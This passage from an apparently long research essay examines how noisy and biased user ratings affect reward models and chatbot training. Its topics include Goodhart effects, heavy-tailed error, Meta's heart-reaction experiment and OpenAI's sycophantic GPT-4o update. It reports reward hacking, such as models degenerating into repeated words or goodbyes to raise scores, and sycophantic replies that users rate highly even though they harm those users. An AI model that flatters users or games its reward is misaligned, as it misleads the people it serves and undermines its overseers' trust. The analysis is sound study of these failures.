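These percentages overstate the models' resistance to noise, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. A reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. If it kept 79%, its accuracy would be 55%. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which had the lowest figure, may therefore have lost most of what it could have learned. The higher figures do show considerable resistance to noise.

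The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, which matches the derivation. Calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 for one dataset with 30% of labels reversed. This drop isn't evidence that the noise improved the model, because the models trained on clean labels had been overconfident, and a model that always predicted 50% would have no calibration error.

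*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test, in which random labels replaced some of the real ones. A random label ranks two replies correctly about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses roughly a quarter of them. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with half the labels replaced still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.532 when all labels were random. Its scores on safety questions fell least, perhaps because safe and unsafe replies differ widely.

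Both tests support the averaging objection for opinions of replies, where 20–28% of labels may be wrong. They support it less well for mood ratings. With 47% of labels reversed, a 90% preference would appear in the data as about 53%, and Shen and colleagues found that accuracy falls well before that point. The researchers also flipped labels in data that already contained human errors, so the total noise was higher than the stated rate.

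### How noisy common datasets are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the program Cleanlab to look for probable labelling errors in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
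| HH-RLHF | People | 39% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 48% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so the figures measure how often labels conflict with a statistical pattern, not how often they are wrong. A high share of flagged labels could mean that the method predicts the labels badly. A language model that always favours long replies produces consistent labels, which Cleanlab is unlikely to flag. UltraFeedback's labels could therefore contain a large systematic error despite the low figure.

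Wang and colleagues found a lower figure for HH-RLHF. On average, their ten reward models scored the rejected reply above the chosen one in about 25% of the training pairs, even though they had trained on those labels. To check this measure, they had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 96% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported it, 54% where the scores were almost equal, and 16% where the scores most strongly contradicted it. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some preferences that people don't have, but the 54% agreement is further evidence that human labels are close to random when two replies are about equally good.

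Pan and colleagues also dispute the idea that reward models simply average errors out. They argue that ordinary training leads a model to memorize wrong labels, especially for prompts where errors are common. In their experiments, which added artificial noise to three of the datasets, models trained the ordinary way predicted clean test labels less accurately than models trained with any of the methods designed for noisy labels.

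### Feedback from real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from paid raters, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what users wrote back to a chatbot, such as thanks, corrections and complaints, in two large sets of chat logs. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate chatbot replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. One model improved on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions. The other barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

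Some of the noise came from errors in detecting feedback. In fully annotated conversations, the language model used for detection found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Other problems were systematic. Some users praised replies because the chatbot had given in to a harmful request, and collecting more logs would only add more such praise.

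Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the criticized replies using the complaints. Training on these rewrites worked better than training on replies the stronger model wrote from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, but worse in all four on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation rather than the feedback. In 1,000 real cases, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the user's complaint and 70% when it did not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that version only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also used automatic judges, which may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback.

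The measure of whether a problem was fixed is weak for real conversations, where it agreed with human checks only slightly better than chance. More importantly, users can name the fault in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-down or a low mood rating. The finding therefore gives little support for using ratings as a training signal.

### Equal accuracy, different results

A reward model's accuracy, even when measured correctly, doesn't fully determine how well a chatbot trained on it will do. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They used each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they optimized a chatbot against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

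More accurate proxies generally gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 candidates and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different gains. Accuracy counts every pair equally, while selection depends mostly on the highest-scoring replies. In line with this, accuracy predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning best when the better reply in each test pair came from near the top of the gold ranking.

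If true rewards and errors were both normally distributed, the proxy's accuracy would determine how much of a rise in its score was a rise in the gold reward. An accuracy of 75% implies a reliability of 0.50, so the share would be half. Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with their best-of-n results and found clear outliers. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell under any proxy as optimization pressure increased, which fits the prediction. With another, it fell under nearly all of them, which random error of the same size for every reply cannot explain.

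## Unequal and heavy-tailed error

The argument that selecting on noisy ratings is harmless assumes that the error has the same spread for every reply and that very large errors almost never occur, but either assumption can fail.

### When some replies have noisier scores

Suppose a company compares two styles of reply by the share of their ratings that are thumbs-up. A rare style, a short guided meditation, got 5 out of 5. A common one, sympathy followed by a suggestion, got 920 out of 1,000. The meditation ranks higher, 100% to 92%, but a style that only 70% of users like will still get five out of five about 17% of the time. A company with 100 such styles, each rated five times, should expect about 17 of them to get perfect scores and outrank the common style.

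Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score toward the average, and it pulls harder when there are fewer ratings. Suppose the company knows from other styles that approval rates vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. That knowledge is worth as much as 20 earlier ratings, 14 of them thumbs-up, so the company adds these to each record:

rare style: (5 + 14) / (5 + 20) = 0.76

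common style: (920 + 14) / (1,000 + 20) = 0.92

The common style now ranks higher. The calculation is Kelley's formula with a reliability of n/(n + 20), where n is the number of ratings, which is 0.20 for the rare style and 0.98 for the common one. Given this prior, the chance that the rare style is truly better is about 1%, and the rare style would need 52 thumbs-up in a row to rank above the common one. The result depends on the prior. If 95% of ratings for other styles were thumbs-up, the same calculation would give 0.96 for the rare style and 0.92 for the common one.

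Shrinkage changes the forecast, but it can change which reply the company chooses only when some scores are more reliable than others. In an example with 100 replies, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The rating error has a standard deviation of 0.5 units for half of the replies and 3 units for the other half, so the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. The best score will be about 7.1 units above average in the noisy half and 2.5 in the steadier half, so the winner will almost always be a noisy reply, with an expected true effect of only 0.7 units. If the company chose on shrunken scores instead, the winner's expected true effect would be about 2.0 units.

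The company in this example still does better than it would by choosing at random. But selection can do harm if the noisier replies are also worse on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied this case with maths and coding problems, where a program can check the answers. They had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each problem. Correct answers scored higher on average in all 18 combinations of reward model, problem set and answering model that they tabulate, but the scores of wrong answers varied more in 16 of them.

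With few candidates, the difference in averages matters most, and with many, the difference in spread does. If the scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

One reward model's scores for grade-school maths had means 1.2 points apart and standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.18, which puts the crossover at about 22 candidates. This figure is rough because the scores were skewed and differed from problem to problem.

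For another reward model, Yano and colleagues looked separately at the problems where adding candidates eventually lowered accuracy. On these, accuracy fell from 16% with 32 candidates to 4% with 8,192, while across all problems it rose from 33% to 37%. The fall partly reflects how they chose the problems, but the results show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems drops sharply. The extra spread among wrong answers doesn't have to come from noisy labels, because wrong answers also differ in how convincing they look.

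Reducing the error in some ratings can even make selection less effective, as an example from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, shows. True effects are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The rating error has a standard deviation of 2 for replies within one unit of the average, and there is no error at all for the others. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every reply, stronger selection would raise the winners' true effect without limit. Here it approaches 1 and stops, because a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling reply with a lucky rating. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the middling replies need the least luck, so the limit is 1.)

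### Which wellbeing conversations would be noisiest

Researchers have measured rating error by person, emotion and scale, but not by topic of conversation, so we have to infer which conversations have larger errors. Three kinds are likely candidates.

- Rare topics: if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 2,500 ratings of replies about work stress has a standard error of 0.02 points. For 25 ratings of replies about an unusual illness, it is 0.2 points.
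- Volatile moods: if one group's moods swing four times as widely as another's for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the company needs about 16 times as many ratings from that group for the same precision.
- Few raters: suppose differences between people account for 60% of the variance. An average of 1,000 ratings from 20 people then has a standard error of about 0.17 points, compared with 0.03 if 1,000 people gave one rating each.

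People in a crisis may well fall into all three groups, which would make the scores least trustworthy where a bad reply could do the most damage. The emotion in the question probably affects reliability too, given how unreliable ratings of anger were in the study by Song and colleagues.

Best-of-n compares replies to the same prompt, so which reply wins depends more on whether some kinds of reply have noisier scores than on whether the topic is noisy. A reward model will have learned from many ratings of ordinary sympathy but few of, say, role-play exercises, so its errors for role-play are probably larger. Role-play would then win too often when there are many candidates. Noisy topics matter when a company selects across conversations, for example by training on the highest-rated 1% of all replies, which would include too many from the noisiest conversations.

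### Errors with heavy tails

Even if every reply's error comes from the same distribution, extreme errors may be too common for selection to work. The tail of a distribution describes how fast large values become rare. A random error Z is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every a > 0

e^(ax) · P(Z > x) → ∞ as x grows

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Of normal errors larger than 4 standard deviations, only about 1% are also larger than 5, and that share falls as the threshold rises. Under a power law with P(Z > x) = 1/x³, the share rises with the threshold. 51% of errors above 4 are also above 5, and 94% of those above 50 are also above 51.

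The shape of the error's tail determines how a reply gets a very high score. Suppose the true effect and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a reply scores 8. A true effect of 4 with an error of 4 is about 9 million times as likely as a true effect of 0 with an error of 8, so top scores contain a good share of true effect. If the error instead follows the power law above, a true effect of 0 with an error of 8 is about 190 times as likely as 4 and 4, so the top-scoring reply is probably an ordinary one whose rating had an unusually large error.

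El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to the true value under different kinds of error.

| True effects | Error | Winners' average true effect as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Levels off, at 0.90 if the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 |
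| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5, the average of all replies |
| No lower limit | Power law, with a heavier tail for worse replies | Falls without limit |

In the first three rows, the error is independent of the true effect, so the winners are never worse than average. In the last row, the error averages zero and has the same variance for every reply, and only its tails differ between replies. The winners still get worse and worse, because the worst replies are the most likely to have a very large error.

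Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates to see how soon the decline would begin. In most of the simulations, the true effects had twice the standard deviation of the errors. The winner's true effect rose throughout when the errors were normal, but when they were moderately heavy-tailed, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then began to fall. The decline can therefore begin at numbers of candidates that companies could use.

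### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are light-tailed, the KL penalty in the training objective limits how far the proxy score can rise. If the true effect and the error are also independent, and the true effect has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true effect without limit. They prove a similar result for selecting all replies above a threshold if the error's tail shrinks faster than an exponential.

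With heavy-tailed scores, a chatbot can reach any average proxy score, however high, at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof makes the chatbot give a tiny share of its replies from the extreme tail. Suppose one reply in a billion scores above 1,000, as under the power law, and the chatbot is changed to give such replies 1% of the time. Their average score is 1,500, so the chatbot's average rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of how much it grew:

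0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16 nats

The exact figure is 0.15, less than a quarter of the KL divergence for best-of-four. If the chatbot instead gives a reply scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, its average again rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the corresponding changes would each raise the average by about 10 points and produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With a normal tail, even the first change would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

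In the first case, 99% of the replies come from the same distribution as before. If true effects are light-tailed, such a small KL divergence cannot change their average much, so users get roughly what the original chatbot gave them. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm.

The theorem shows that such chatbots exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. One-in-a-billion replies would hardly ever come up in training, though training can approach them in small steps. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. They trained a small language model on the sum and adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. At first the model wrote sensible text that used "the" rather often. Later its text consisted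 largely of that word, and the proxy score passed a billion.

Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can multiply a reply's probability by at most n. With n = 100, a one-in-a-billion reply becomes at most a one-in-ten-million reply, whereas the example above requires a ten-million-fold increase.

### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for the chatbot's texts, but the larger model's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores also found little. If a chatbot used the best input from that search 1% of the time,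 its average score would rise by only 0.026 points, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13.35 nats.

Later findings are mostly similar. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the top 20% of another reward model's scores for competition maths closely fit a normal tail, although the rest of the distribution is irregular. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that scores from widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

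Zhang and colleagues therefore had to create heavy tails to study them. They raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. When they trained a chatbot on these scores with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. This transformation leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n would have picked the same replies with the original scores.

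The results in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) don't contradict the others, though they seem to. Across 500 prompts, Hsu, Lei and Chen found tails ranging from light to heavy, but they had scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. By "heavy" they mean that many replies score close to 1, not that a few score enormously high.

None of these tests rules out heavy tails. A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about one-in-a-million replies. Light-tailed scores can also come with heavy-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. And none of the tests used a reward model trained on mood ratings.

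### What a bounded scale rules out

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has two possible values, and a rating on a slider from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most 9 points. The error in a raw rating, or in an average of ratings, is therefore bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. This protects a company that selects directly on ratings from heavy-tailed error, but not from unequal error, since the perfect record of five thumbs-up out of five also came from a bounded scale.

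A bounded scale also has a drawback. If 5% of the replies get a 10, the most a company can do is choose only from those, which takes a KL divergence of 3.0 nats. Generating more candidates beyond that point brings no gain. A reply that got someone through a terrible night might score the same 10 as a good joke. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about trading shares, where a bounded reward would give a trading program no incentive to account for the rare huge gains and losses.

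The safeguard of bounded ratings can disappear when a reward model replaces them. Han and colleagues' model predicts the probability of a heart, which stays between 0 and 1, but Bradley–Terry scores have no limits. A reply that wins 99% of its comparisons with another scores 4.6 points higher, and one that wins 99.99% scores 9.2 points higher. If a reply wins every comparison, even if there are only five, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and only limits on training keep the learned gap finite. Bounded ratings can thus produce very large scores, though measurements so far suggest that these usually don't form a heavy tail.

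Light tails alone do not make selection safe, because the reassuring theorems also assume that error is independent of true effect. Kwa and colleagues write that this assumption seems to be violated in practice. They think this is the most likely reason the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. The rating scale itself creates some dependence, since a reply that deserves a 10 can be rated too low but not too high.

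Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show how much dependence normal errors can tolerate. If the true effects vary more than the errors, stronger selection still raises the true effect, whatever the correlation between the two. Wellbeing ratings can fall far short of that condition. At a reliability of 0.01, the error has about ten times the standard deviation of the true effects. Writing r for the correlation between error and true effect, the expected true effect rises with the score only if

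σ_T + r·σ_Z > 0

so any correlation below about −0.1 would make higher-scoring replies worse on average. That would happen if users consistently overrated less helpful replies by enough to reverse the true order. A pattern of this size would explain only about 1% of the variance in the error, so it would be hard to notice among the random variation.

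## Random error compared with systematic error

A pattern that explains only 1% of the variance in single ratings can still decide which replies win once a company averages many of them. Write B for the systematic error in the ratings of one kind of reply and Z for the random error, so that a score is S = T + B + Z. If k users rate the reply independently, the expected squared error of their average is

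B² + σ_Z²/k

Suppose B is 0.2 points on the mood slider and the random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. B contributes about 4% of the squared error in a single rating, half in the average of 25 ratings, and 99% in the average of 2,500. The average of 2,500 ratings is very precise, but it is still wrong by about 0.2 points.

Whether an error counts as random depends on what would change if the company collected the ratings again. If the same user answered on another evening, their mood would differ but their habits would not. A different user would also have different habits. For a chatbot with millions of users, collecting ratings again usually means asking other users the same question in the same way.

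### Four hard cases

A user in a bad mood may rate every reply 2 points lower than usual. If bad moods are equally common among the users who get each reply, this error is random, and averaging more ratings reduces it. But a chatbot gives some replies mainly to unhappy people. If users who receive a helpline number end the evening at 3 on the slider, while other users end it at 6, helplines will look harmful no matter how many ratings the company collects. To remove this systematic error, the company would have to choose at random which users in the same situation get the number.

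Han and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the labels also came from separate conversations. They took a public dataset of paired replies, dropped one reply from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest. It ranked pairs only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. But because the replies were dropped at random, good replies were no more common after cheerful prompts than after gloomy ones. In real traffic, good replies may be more common after cheerful prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the helpline problem.

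A user who always taps thumbs-up adds the same error to every reply's rating. Asking that user again doesn't help, but ratings from other users allow a fair comparison between replies if habitual approvers make up the same share of each reply's raters. Suppose 30% of users approve of everything, and of the rest, 60% like reply A and 50% like reply B. The recorded approval rates will be 72% and 65%. Both are too high, and will stay too high with more ratings, but A still ranks above B. However, if the habitual approvers mostly use the chatbot for role-play, role-play replies will be overrated relative to other replies, and more ratings from the same mix of users won't correct this.

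In the third case, users leave ratings mostly when pleased. Suppose reply A raises the mood of half its users by 1 point and does nothing for the others, for an average gain of 0.5. Reply B raises the mood of 60% by 1 point and lowers the mood of the other 40% by 2, for an average loss of 0.2. If 10% of the pleased users leave a thumbs-up and 1% of the others leave a thumbs-down, 91% of A's ratings will be positive, compared with 94% of B's. More ratings collected this way would only make the company surer that B is better, so it needs answers from the users who didn't respond.

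Selective answering can also distort ratings in the other direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen to rate. They warn that problematic conversations may be overrepresented.

A flattering reply that feels good now and does harm later may get an accurate mood rating. But as a measure of how the reply affects the user over the next month, that rating is too high, and it will be too high for most people who get the reply. More ratings of the same kind can't correct this, because users answer before the harm has happened.

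### Love reactions on Meta's assistant

Meta's experiment with Love reactions contains both random and systematic error. The labels were extremely noisy because hearts are rare, yet Han and colleagues trained a useful reward model on them. In a test on 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts, rather than recognizing better replies.

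The live results are stronger evidence. The 0.95 correlation between average scores and changes in live hearts came from ten chatbot versions, all ordinary updates that Meta had not directly optimized for hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight on the heart model and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Reward model's average score | Rise in hearts the scores imply | Rise in hearts among users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
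|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | | | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | 18% | 9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | 33% | 28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users who had no part in the training data left more hearts, so much of the random error in the labels must have averaged out. Hearts rose less than the scores implied, as expected if training partly selected for random errors that happened to be favorable. But both implied rises lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the live results (1% to 19% and 19% to 37%). The shortfall was also smaller for the version with the larger weight, whereas in the normal model it grows with optimization pressure. The comparison is rough because hearts made up only 10% of the training data, so the scores are not real heart rates. Still, there is no clear sign that selecting on random error reduced Meta's gains much.

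The goodbyes came from a systematic error. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. This was a real pattern in users' behaviour, and training taught the chatbot to exploit it. The version with the larger weight answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Even the version with the smaller weight answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which is a poor way to respond to a user who has had a bad day.

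The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, though. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the training mainly changed the chatbot's tone, making it more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Among the most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is much harder to tell from a transcript whether the extra warmth did those users any good than to spot a repeated goodbye.

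The heart model had other biases. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe conversations out of the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Helpfulness also fell from 1.53 to 1.28 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means that a typical reply from the version with the larger weight would win about 44% of comparisons with one from the baseline.

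### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI, the update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on April 24 and 25.

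Bias explains this episode better than noise. If lucky errors in the training ratings had produced the model's high scores, new users should have liked it less, but the trial users approved of it too. Noise also doesn't consistently favour one behaviour. It might have favoured proverbs in one training run and very short replies in the next, whereas this model moved towards agreeing with users, which OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour.

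ChatGPT's scale is also evidence against noise as the explanation. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a thousand rated one message a week, and a tenth of those messages were flattering, the company would collect 50,000 ratings of flattery every week. The share of thumbs-up among them would have a standard error of at most about 0.2 percentage points.

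Noise may still have contributed indirectly. Adding a second signal to a reward weakens selection on the first, even if the second is pure noise. If the two signals are independent, vary equally and have equal weight, replies chosen by their sum gain only 71% as much on the main signal as replies chosen by that signal alone. If the main signal was limiting flattery, some flattery would have returned even if the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been random. Outsiders can't tell how large this effect was, because OpenAI has not published the weights or the results of the trial, but the effect does not explain why trial users liked the result.

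In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That describes a systematic error, since more short-term feedback would have had the same fault. The company said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. This would help with flattery that users come to dislike, but not with flattery they continue to enjoy while it harms them.

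### How people rate flattery and what it does to them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of flattering advice, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

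Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. But flattery also made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they had been right, depending on the experiment, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a company couldn't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

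The higher ratings appeared in all three experiments, each with different participants, so random error is a very unlikely explanation. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot was rated 0.46 points higher on a 7-point scale, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the confidence interval. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the flattering chatbot will be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. A company would learn almost nothing from a single comparison, but with 1,000 it would be practically certain to find that the flattering chatbot gets higher ratings. Averaging out the random error would make the chatbot worse in this case, because the noise had been hiding the bias toward flattery.

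Cheng and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, and their experiments have other limits as evidence about it. The comparison chatbot criticized what users had done rather than staying neutral, so users' dislike of criticism may explain some of the gap in ratings. And some people who discussed their own conflicts may have been right not to apologize.

Ibrahim and colleagues did compare the affirming chatbot with a neutral one. The affirming chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives, but across the trial's 12 sessions they found its conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than people who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional wellbeing was no better. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6%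 most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

First impressions can cause systematic error too. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. A company that collected only first-session ratings would overestimate the later advantage of warmth by 7 points. Recruiting more first-time users would not reduce this error.

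Immediate ratings can also be too low. Luettgau and colleagues found that people's wellbeing dipped only temporarily after they discussed a personal problem. A chatbot trained on ratings collected right after the conversation might still learn to steer users away from their problems.

Thumbs ratings from real conversations show the same kind of bias. Sharma and colleagues had language models flag conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when a user had acted against their own values or judgment, and those users had often expressed regret. This suggests that users' ratings reflect a harm only once they have noticed it. The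 evidence is observational, however, so it does not show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

The bias did not fully carry over to the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used the model to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts written to invite this kind of behaviour. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of problematic ones much.

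### A test that separates the two errors

A company can measure the two errors separately by checking its winning replies twice. For each of many prompts, it first picks the highest-rated of 100 replies, along with one reply at random for comparison. It then shows both to new users in the same situations and collects ratings the same way as before. The winners' lead over the random replies should fall to its long-run size, and the drop measures how much of the original lead came from selecting on random error.

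For the second check, the company randomly assigns users to get either winning or random replies, and measures their wellbeing days or weeks later. The gap between the winners' lead in fresh ratings and their lead in later wellbeing measures systematic error. Writing L for each lead,

L_original − L_later = (L_original − L_fresh) + (L_fresh − L_later)

Suppose the winners lead by 2.5 points in the original ratings, 1.5 in fresh ratings, and 0.4 in wellbeing a month later, all on the same scale. Random error then accounts for 1.0 point of the overestimate and systematic error for 1.1. Under the normal model, the reliability of the original ratings is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.6.

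The fresh ratings must have the same biases as the original ones. If the original ratings came only from users who felt like answering, and the company pays a random sample to answer the second time, the first drop will reflect both random error and the effect of selective answering.

A reward model may also score unfamiliar replies wrongly for reasons unrelated to noisy labels. To separate these errors from the noise, the company could train a second reward model on a separate set of ratings and use it to score the winning replies too. The drop from the first model's scores to the second's would measure the luck in the first set of ratings. The gap between the second model's scores and fresh users' ratings would measure the errors that both models share.

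The second check is much harder than the first, because chatbots' effects on later wellbeing are small. The company would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A single reply probably has a smaller effect than that, so the company would do better to compare a chatbot that always sends the winning replies with one that sends ordinary replies.

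Later reports can also be biased, because someone who has grown fond of a flattering chatbot may describe the past month too favourably. A good mood also fades even when nothing has gone wrong, and this fading counts as systematic error only if the company was trying to produce a lasting effect.

No known published study applies both checks to wellbeing ratings, though one may exist. Meta's live test comes close to the first check, but it was for hearts rather than wellbeing ratings, and it used a reward model's scores in place of original ratings. The GPT-4o trial shows the danger of stopping after the first check, since fresh users confirmed that people liked the model and OpenAI released it partly for that reason.

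The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to the second check, because it compares ratings after each conversation with people's satisfaction with their social lives. But the researchers instructed their chatbot to be affirming rather than selecting highly rated replies, so the trial can't show how much more affirming selection on ratings would have made a chatbot. A company that adopted the delayed follow-up questions proposed by Anderson and colleagues would have the later outcomes needed to measure this.

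## How much optimization a noisy rating can bear

In the normal model of random error, choosing from more replies always helps, so a company never has to stop optimizing. But real reward models have a stopping point, beyond which scores keep rising while the replies get worse. Researchers have mapped this point in experiments where a large reward model stands in for the user. Their curves show how it depends on the amount of data and the noise in that data, which is enough for a rough calculation about wellbeing ratings.

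### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. The curves are simplest when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the original chatbot's average gold reward set to zero, the gold reward R follows

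best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial, using best-of-n data for up to 1,000 candidates. The best-of-n formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

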